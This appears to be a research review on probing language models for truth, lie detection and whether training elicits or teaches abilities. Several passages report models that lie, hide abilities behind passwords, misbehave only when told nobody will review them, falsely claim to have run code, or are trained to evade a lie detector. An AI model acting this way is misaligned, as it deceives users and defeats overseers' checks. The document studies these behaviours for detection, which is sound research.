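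These rates probably understate the worst case. The prompts are fixed, and a questioner who adapted to each model could probably get higher rates. The benchmark also counts only outright falsehoods. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

A more basic limit of the method is that somebody has to find a neutral question that the model answers correctly. If a model gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, only an examination of its internals could show that it had what it needed to answer correctly.

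### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a signal in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They used short, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and recorded the model's representation at the punctuation that ends each one. If $\mu^+$ is the average over true statements and $\mu^-$ the average over false ones, the truth direction is simply

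$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

A probe then classifies a new statement by how far its representation lies along $\theta$. In the two larger models, of 13 and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on statements comparing numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. The two kinds of statement have little in common except that some are true and some are false, so this result is much better evidence that $\theta$ tracks truth than accuracy on a single topic would be.

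A language model might represent how likely text is instead of whether it is true, since true statements are often more likely than false ones. Negated statements help distinguish these possibilities. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although that makes the statement false. Among negated statements about translations, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones on some data of this kind, so the models must represent something relevant to truth besides how likely the text is.

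Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction is causal. They asked the model to label translation statements as true or false, and added $\theta$ to the representations of false statements or subtracted it from those of true ones. On their scale, 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it did real truths, or the reverse. These are the results for the 13-billion-weight model:

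| Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, city statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression, same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The directions in the first two rows classified the translation statements about equally well, but one had roughly twice the effect of the other. In the last row, a direction taken from text with no truth value also had a large effect on the answers, perhaps because truth and probability are closely correlated in these statements. A large causal effect therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

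Marks and Tegmark note that their statements can't separate truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". The true answer to a question about a capital city is also commonly believed and verifiable, but popular misconceptions are commonly believed and false, and a determined questioner would ask about those.

### Searching for truth without labels

Another drawback of labelled statements is that people can label only what they already know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

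For each yes-or-no question, they write one version that ends in "Yes", $x^+$, and one that ends in "No", $x^-$. They compute the model's representation of each, then subtract the average over all the "Yes" versions from the "Yes" representations and likewise for "No". This is meant to remove the trivial difference between the two words. They then fit a linear probe that turns each representation into a probability $p$ of being true, by minimising

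$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

The squared difference is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make it small, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. This penalty is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, even after Burns and colleagues had corrected the answer threshold, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Another test used prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions, which can make a model more likely to keep answering wrongly. Most of the models stayed about as accurate as before, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same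 model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The internal signal therefore stayed reliable under a prompt that made the model's answers less accurate, as worst-case truthfulness would require, but this result covers only one model and one kind of misleading prompt.

### Why consistency does not single out truth

The loss is the same whether the probe assigns a statement and its negation probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 or 0.9 and 0.1, so it doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

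Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove more generally that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let $h$ be 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$. The first term becomes $[h-h]^2=0$. The second is the smaller of $h$ and $1-h$, squared, which is also 0. The loss therefore doesn't favour truth over other such properties, so the outcome depends on which features stand out most in the activations. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could find a given property or that training would settle on it.

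Farquhar and colleagues then made other features stand out. They trained CCS probes to judge whether film reviews were positive, using activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly. In a more natural version, each prompt mentioned what a character named Alice thought of the review, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get an equally clear effect.

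Plots of the activations still showed a smaller separation between positive and negative reviews within each of Alice's opinions, so a labelled probe could probably have recovered the sentiment. CCS picked the wrong feature from a representation that also contained the right one, as did the linear probes that relied on a high-variance background in Waterbirds. Two simpler methods without any consistency requirement behaved much like CCS, which suggests that the requirement contributed little to CCS's results.

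### Negation and the idea of belief

Probes trained with labels can also learn the wrong feature. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks on activations from a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights. The training statements covered topics such as animals, cities and companies, and hardly any contained a negation. They then tested the probes on scientific facts and on the same kind of facts with "not" added.

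| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after adding the plain facts and negated company statements to training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

A probe that scores below 50% on negated statements does worse than guessing, so it may be detecting whether two things belong together, as the Earth and the Sun do, and ignoring the "not". CCS did no better on these data, with 50% to 57% accuracy. In two of the three layers, its probes had mostly learned which statement in a pair contained the negation, even though subtracting the averages should have hidden this.

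Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better data would fully solve this. Anyone who labels statements will choose ones with settled answers, so "true" and "true and commonly believed" will nearly always get the same labels. Requiring probabilities to be consistent doesn't distinguish the two either, because the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is not, also equals 1.

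Levinstein and Herrmann also question whether a successful probe would measure what the model believes. If an uncle's stock tips are always wrong, his nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing them, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or invest by them. They argue that a pattern of activations counts as a belief only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and the pattern can be wrong. The requirement of use is the causal condition again, and Marks and Tegmark's intervention is evidence that some truth directions meet it. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs, because tracking the truth could help a model predict text.

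### Typos, rewording and translation

A probe may fail on altered statements because of the probe itself or because of how the model represents those statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, distinguished these causes by training new probes on the altered statements. If a new probe also fails, true and false statements have become harder to tell apart in the model's representations.

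They took statements from four datasets and altered them using typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation, and machine translation into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the altered statements were by their perplexity, which is high when a model gives the words of a text low probability. They tested ten models with a linear probe, a small neural network, and P(True), the model's own judgement.

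On the simplest dataset, every method initially separated true from false statements in Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of at least 0.96. Separability fell as perplexity rose, with a standardised slope of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True), the model's own judgement. The internal signal was therefore brittle, but less so than that judgement. Restricting the test to exam questions that the model normally answered correctly raised the starting scores but didn't slow the decline.

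Some results were more encouraging. Negation barely affected the neural-network probe, which suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's failures came from their probes, not the representation. True and false statements about sociology and marketing stayed separable, while those about history did not, and how familiar a topic was in pretraining didn't seem to explain the difference. Gemma-3 4B hardly degraded (slope −0.07), and the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, degraded most (−1.53). Larger Llama models were slightly more robust when tested with P(True), so the 70B model's bad result may partly reflect how hard it is to fit a probe to larger representations.

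Separability fell even though Haller and colleagues allowed a new readout for each kind of change, which is an easier test than fixing one in advance. Some of the loss may not come from a flaw in the model, since heavy typos or a poor translation can make a statement unclear to anyone. But nobody had picked the changes to do the most damage, so a deliberate search would presumably find worse ones.

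Truth probes can fail on inputs chosen against them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found such failures using prompts that gave models the persona of someone with false beliefs. Changing the model can also make detectors worse. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities got much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

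### Unsupervised elicitation and its stress tests

Newer methods that need no labelled data do much better than CCS on standard tests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe internal coherence maximisation, a method by Wen and colleagues. It searches for a set of true/false labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other. On small training sets, fine-tuning a model on these labels matched fine-tuning on the correct ones. This is among the clearest results in favour of elicitation, because if the correct labels add nothing to labels derived from the model itself, the model must already have held what the task required.

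Canavan and colleagues suspected that the standard datasets were too easy, because truth was the most prominent feature in them, true and false examples were balanced, and every question had an answer. They removed each of these advantages in turn. They tested CCS, other unsupervised probes, and a method related to Wen and colleagues' that takes less compute and gives the model its own earlier labels as examples in the prompt. They also tested "easy-to-hard" probes, trained with labels on simple number comparisons in the hope that they would work on harder questions.

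In one experiment, distracting features were added to pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems to compete with truth. When a character in the prompt agreed with one solution at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with changes of tense. On a collection of political claims, nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched factual correctness, even though the prompt asked for factual correctness.

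Balance in the training data matters because the failures people most want to detect are rare. In one test, the methods had to rank harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no method exceeded an AUC of 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those examples. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version. But unsupervised probes trained only on wrong mathematical solutions did as well as those trained on a balanced set, which surprised the researchers.

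To test questions without an answer, they mixed the mathematics with political value judgements. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the value judgements. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean equal confidence on both, and every method stayed below 60%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the prompting method labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. By Hilton's definition, such overconfidence can lead to negligent falsehoods, because the model gives a firm answer where it should have expressed doubt.

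No method was reliable across the three challenges. Combining several probes, or adding easy labelled examples to an unsupervised loss, helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so they haven't shown that Wen and colleagues' best result would fail in the same way. More broadly, they worry that such failures would go unnoticed, because people most need unsupervised methods where they have no correct answers, and so could not tell that a method had picked out the wrong feature.

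### Rewarding a model with its own features

Another approach uses internal signals to change what the model says. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this with Google's Gemma-3-12B, which makes many false claims in long answers:

1. A stronger model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labels the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. Probes on Gemma's activations learn to find the claims and predict these labels.
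2. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma must choose whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Further probes, again trained on Gemini's verdicts, score the retraction or correction.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts Gemma to earn higher scores, while the probes keep reading a frozen copy of the original model.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma, but training the model accounts for only a small part of this. Better first drafts contributed 10 of the 58 points. Resolving flagged claims contributed another 13, and leaving the corrections in the text contributed 35, because the model then made fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Without the training, the same probes and inserted corrections reduced false claims by about 31%. The trained model made as many checkable claims per answer as before, about 63, so its answers had not simply become vaguer.

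With 256 possible corrections for each false claim, choosing by probe score also gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than choosing by Gemma's own grades. A better grading prompt might have narrowed that gap, and the probes had the advantage of training on Gemini's labels. But those labels mostly taught the probes which of Gemma's features to read, so the result suggests that Gemma's activations distinguish good corrections from bad ones better than its stated grades do. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) likewise uses internal signals as a reward during training.

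The most useful figures for worst-case truthfulness come from the probe that flags claims, which caught 56% of the false claims in use. Of the claims it flagged, 85% were false. The false claims it caught are plausibly negligent, since Gemma's activations showed that they were doubtful. For the other 44%, the activations may have contained no sign of the error, or the probe may have missed it. Even with the flag, the system failed to fix or properly retract 42% of the caught claims. Hilton's 99.9% target is far stricter, but at 63 claims per answer, a model that met it would still put a negligent falsehood in about 6% of its answers, assuming that errors were independent.

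Prasad and colleagues tested the system on the same kind of questions they had trained it on, and no one was trying to fool the probes. Reinforcement learning itself creates some pressure to fool them, because it favours any output that scores well, including one that a probe wrongly approves. Gemini's checks showed real improvement over 360 training steps, so it was evidently easier for Gemma to learn better corrections than to exploit the probes' mistakes. Prasad and colleagues say that more training might reverse this.

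## How can drawing out an ability be told apart from teaching it?

Prasad and colleagues improved Gemma's answers, but the improvement may have come partly from what Gemma already represented and partly from the stronger model whose verdicts were used to train the probes. Better behaviour after training can nearly always be explained either as drawing out an existing ability or as teaching a new one. Four tests help to tell the two apart, though each can mislead.

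| Test | Result that suggests elicitation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Information: how much does the intervention supply? | Very little is enough | A small intervention can fail to bring out an ability that is there |
| Control model: does it also work without the relevant pretraining? | It fails on the control | The control may lack much more than the ability in question |
| Transfer: does the gain reach cases unlike the examples? | The gain covers things the examples could not have taught | A newly taught general rule also transfers |
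| Removal: does the gain disappear when the knowledge is removed? | It disappears | Removal may be incomplete, or may damage other abilities |

### Why counting parameters is not enough

The easiest way to measure the size of an intervention is to count the parameters it changes. Moving one threshold repaired most of Qwen3-0.6B's yes-or-no answers. A new readout that separates two classes on a ResNet-50 has 2,049 parameters, one weight for each of the 2,048 entries in the feature vector and an offset. The image encoder in a large CLIP model has about 300 million parameters.

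| Intervention | Numbers changed | Storage at 32 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1 | 4 bytes |
| Binary readout on a ResNet-50 | 2,049 | 8.2 kilobytes |
| Full encoder | about 300 million | 1.2 gigabytes |

These sizes limit how much information training could have added to the model, but the actual amount may be far smaller. On Waterbirds, the new readout was trained on about 500 images, each labeled with one of two bird types and one of two backgrounds. Those labels hold at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. Fine-tuning all 300 million weights of an encoder on the same images would change about 146,000 times as many numbers as training the readout did, but the labels would still hold at most 125 bytes.

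The choice of data also supplies information. Balancing the groups gave the readout information about which feature defined the label, although nobody set a parameter to specify it. A prompt can supply a textbook's worth of information without changing any parameters. Even trying 1,000 prompts on labelled questions and keeping the best one supplies up to 10 bits.

A single example can therefore provide a lot of information. Suppose a model could follow any of 1,024 rules, and a user who knows the right one picks an example that fits only that rule. The example rules out the other 1,023, which provides 10 bits of information, even if its label is only "yes" or "no". A yes-or-no label on a randomly chosen example would provide at most one bit on average, so most of the 10 bits come from the user's choice of example.

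Donoway and colleagues measure what a model absorbs from its training labels. They record the model's loss on each example just before training on it, and add up how far these losses lie above the finished model's average loss on new data:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big].$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model before it trains on example $i$, $\theta^*$ is the finished model, and EDL stands for excess description length. Suppose two models start by guessing at yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both are almost always right after 100 examples. If one reaches that accuracy after a single example, its EDL is about 1 bit, while if the other improves steadily over all 100, its EDL is about 50 bits. Comparing accuracy before and after training would show no difference between them.

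*Bits That Count* applied this measure to real language models and found that elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to elicit much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited the number of parameters trained. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while recovering 95% took thousands or tens of thousands.

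Some of these quick gains may come from format. A model that solves a problem but writes the answer in a form the marking program rejects will score zero until it learns the right form, and learning the form takes very little information. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

Small interventions can also miss abilities. *The Elicitation Game* tested elicitation methods on language models trained to hide abilities unless given a password. On a coding task, only fine-tuning revealed the abilities of the models trained with the paper's new hiding method. Anyone who tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that those models couldn't write the code.

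### Control models and transfer

A control model can show how much an intervention achieves when the model has nothing hidden to bring out. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) combined this check with a small intervention. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to behave badly, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the response. They trained matching controls to behave well in all cases. Using ten kinds of prompt attack, they could not distinguish the badly behaved models from their controls.

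Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned a random 5% of the parameters on 450 examples that showed the bad behaviour openly. For each of the five behaviours they tried, the model that had been hiding the behaviour learned to show it more strongly than its control did. This difference depended on how many parameters they tuned. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with all of them, both learned the behaviour and the difference disappeared.

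The method also worked on a habit that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Training 5% of a set of add-on weights on examples of this gave 64% of the score from training all of them. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which a large search of prompts had never triggered. Safety training might also explain the 0%, by making the model slow to learn those two behaviours. But that doesn't explain the results for Gemma-3-27B. It learned to express distress, a known tendency, with 5% of the weights trained, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or fill its replies with birds.

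These are tendencies more than abilities, since any of these models could write a false claim about running code if asked. The experiments show that a small intervention can reveal a hidden habit, but it is less clear that it would also reveal hidden knowledge.

Transfer is strong evidence that training drew out an existing ability when the gain covers something the training examples could not have contained. For example, adversarial fine-tuning on TinyImageNet improved CLIP's recognition of adversarially altered images of flowers. But if a model trained to add two-digit numbers can then add five-digit ones, it may have learned addition from that training.

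### Does alignment training mostly select existing abilities?

The best-known claim that later training draws out existing abilities came from LIMA, a 2023 project in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model on 1,000 examples and got a model that followed instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that alignment, meaning training a model to respond helpfully to users, mostly teaches it which format to use. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond 1,000 examples. The two sides could not settle this because the hypothesis didn't define knowledge or say how much training counts as superficial.

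Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced those terms with the length of a computer program. Given a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\ \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

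The program can contain a prompt, training examples or add-on weights, so the lengths of all three are measured in the same unit. According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one with a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and kept the best for each length. They compressed prompts and training examples with the model itself, so text to which the model already assigns high probability adds very little to the program's length.

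On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. In a control with random weights, the smaller Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% with any program tried, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%.

Higher accuracy required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, needed a 6.2-gigabyte program to reach its best score. Whether adaptation is superficial therefore depends on how accurate the model has to be, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a cutoff.

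The results also suggest that a linear readout can fail even when a model already holds most of what a task requires in a form that a prompt can use. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training on a few examples at medium lengths, and add-on weights at the longest. Retraining only the model's output layer, which is a linear readout, gave programs that were neither short nor accurate.

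Short programs are weaker evidence of elicitation than they look, however. The first few thousand bits may mostly teach the answer format. The hypothesis predicts this, but it makes the rise from low accuracy less impressive. A short program can also do a lot of computing. For example, a program containing only the rules of chess and a learning procedure can become very strong by playing against itself, without any pretrained model. Ruling this out requires knowing the length of the shortest program that works without the model, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't estimate.

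Their comparison of models before and after post-training has a similar ambiguity. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits then made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe post-training as making existing abilities easier to reach. But it may also have moved information from the program into the weights, and the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

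### Training on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong training, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2023, is meant for tasks that people can't label reliably. It fine-tunes a strong model on the imperfect labels of a weaker one. The hope is that the labels will show the strong model which task to do without teaching it the weaker model's mistakes. The usual measure of success, which Kane and colleagues also report for one of their experiments, is the share of the performance gap recovered:

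$$\frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{weak}}}.$$

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 80% has recovered two thirds of the gap.

A student model that is more accurate than its teacher has done more than copy, but the extra accuracy needn't come from pretraining. If the teacher's mistakes are random, any learner can average them out over enough examples. Researchers could measure how much of the gain comes from averaging by using the same labels to train a model that lacks the relevant pretraining.

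### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to improve a language model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Because the model writes all the answers it learns from, one might expect the method only to bring out abilities the model already had.

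Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models did better with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. This reversal can happen if training makes some answers reliable and others unreachable. Suppose the original model has a 5% chance on each of 100 problems, while the trained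 model has a 90% chance on 80 of them and none on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 72 on average and the original solves 5. With 256 attempts, the trained model solves 80 and the original solves nearly all 100.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the whole pass@k curve. This fits the idea that new abilities need outside information. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also raised pass@256, by adding a teacher's guidance on problems at the limit of the model's ability.

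Other results support the first half of Yue and colleagues' finding better than the second. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. The original already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so these abilities were barely hidden. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores correspond to 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop could be a single problem.

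### What one correct sample in a thousand means

A rare correct answer is weak evidence of a stable ability because it may be a lucky guess. Answers in AIME, a mathematics contest that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 tries (pass@1024). Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K and 5 of 6 in AIME, so luck explains few of these successes. Programming tests are very hard to pass by guessing.

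But a model that reasons validly once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who asks once and can't check the answer. Such rare success shows that the model can produce each step, but not whether it can reliably choose the right steps. If training raises the success rate from 0.1% to 90%, the model may have learned to choose them, which is arguably a new ability.

The same problem affects evidence about single tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mostly promotes tokens that were among the original model's top candidates. But if a solution depends on ten choices and the original model makes each one correctly 20% of the time, it will find the solution about once in 10 million attempts.

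Studies of the models' internals disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the output distribution but not the internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features that training seemed to build from scratch. Those it describes respond to the final-answer template and to phrases such as "we can write", so they may reflect a new style of writing more than new reasoning.

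### Evidence for new abilities

To show that training added an ability, researchers need to test the model on problems that the original model almost never solves. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information, and two attempts by the trained model beat sixteen by the original. But sixteen attempts are too few to rule out an ability that the original has and rarely shows. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) used problems that the original models had failed 1,024 times. Given another 1,024 attempts, three trained models with 1.5 billion weights solved fewer than 10% of these problems, and one with 7 billion solved 21%. Some of these successes could be chance, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row and a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024.

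Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) present a much stronger case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted a puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming language they had invented, so the solutions could not have been in any pretraining data. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved every test puzzle.

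This result is hard to classify with the information test. Each step graded 768 programs, and when under 1% of them succeed, each pass or fail carries less than 0.08 bits. The rewards in those 450 steps therefore supplied at most about 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes, not counting the warm-up. Such a small amount could suggest elicitation, but the model got there through a long search guided by a checker.

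Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do beforehand. A model may have every skill a task needs without being able to combine them. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The problems required sequences of both. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

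| Training before reinforcement learning | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, no combinations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, 100 combinations | 18.0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Both operations, 300 combinations | 89.3% | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| One operation, 300 combinations | 3.3% | 0.3% | 17.2% |

The model in the first row performed each operation perfectly in isolation, but reinforcement learning achieved nothing because the model never produced a complete solution. Gemma-3-1B, with the same preparation, also solved no test problems before reinforcement learning but averaged 47.6% afterwards. It had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

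The model in the last row scored 0% when asked to perform the second operation alone, yet it sometimes used that operation correctly within a sequence. Testing a skill separately can therefore miss an ability the model has.

Qu's experiments used small models and artificial tasks, but they show how both sides of the dispute can be right. When a model already finds complete solutions sometimes, training mostly makes it find them more often. When it has the parts of a solution but almost never combines them, training can enable it to find solutions that it could not find in practice before. In this second case, the parts come from earlier training but the combination is new, so neither "elicitation" nor "acquisition" describes the whole change.

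### Removing the knowledge

If a method only draws out knowledge, it should stop working once the knowledge is gone. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, checked this for a method adapted from criminal investigation, in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among false ones and the examiner looks for signs of recognition. Dingeto gave language models multiple-choice questions and recorded the activation vector at the end of each option. Using questions that a model answered correctly when it had no reason to hide anything, he computed the difference between the correct option's vector and the mean of the wrong options' vectors, then averaged it across questions. On a new question, he took the option whose vector lay furthest along this average direction as the one the model "recognises".

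The signal still worked when the model was made to conceal what it knew. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to answer wrongly unless given a trigger, it picked out the hidden correct answer 85% of the time, compared with about 30% for facts the model didn't know. In a password-locked version, it did so 93% of the time. When Dingeto then applied RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's representations of a chosen subject, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown facts.

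The drop is good evidence that the signal depended on the model's knowledge. Unlearning doesn't change the wording of the options, so a probe that relied on clues in the text should have kept working. The unlearning wasn't fully selective, though. When Dingeto targeted only cybersecurity knowledge, recognition of cybersecurity answers fell to 34%, but recognition of biology answers also fell, from 91% to 68%.

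The absence of a signal doesn't prove that the knowledge has left the weights. RMU works by disrupting the activations that the test measures, and earlier research found that light fine-tuning can restore much of what unlearning seems to remove. Under the information test, such a recovery would count as elicitation. Dingeto acknowledges this and adds that the test can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. The test can also miss knowledge that the model still uses. When he trained one model to evade the test, its signal fell to the level of unknown facts, but it still answered correctly whenever its trigger appeared.
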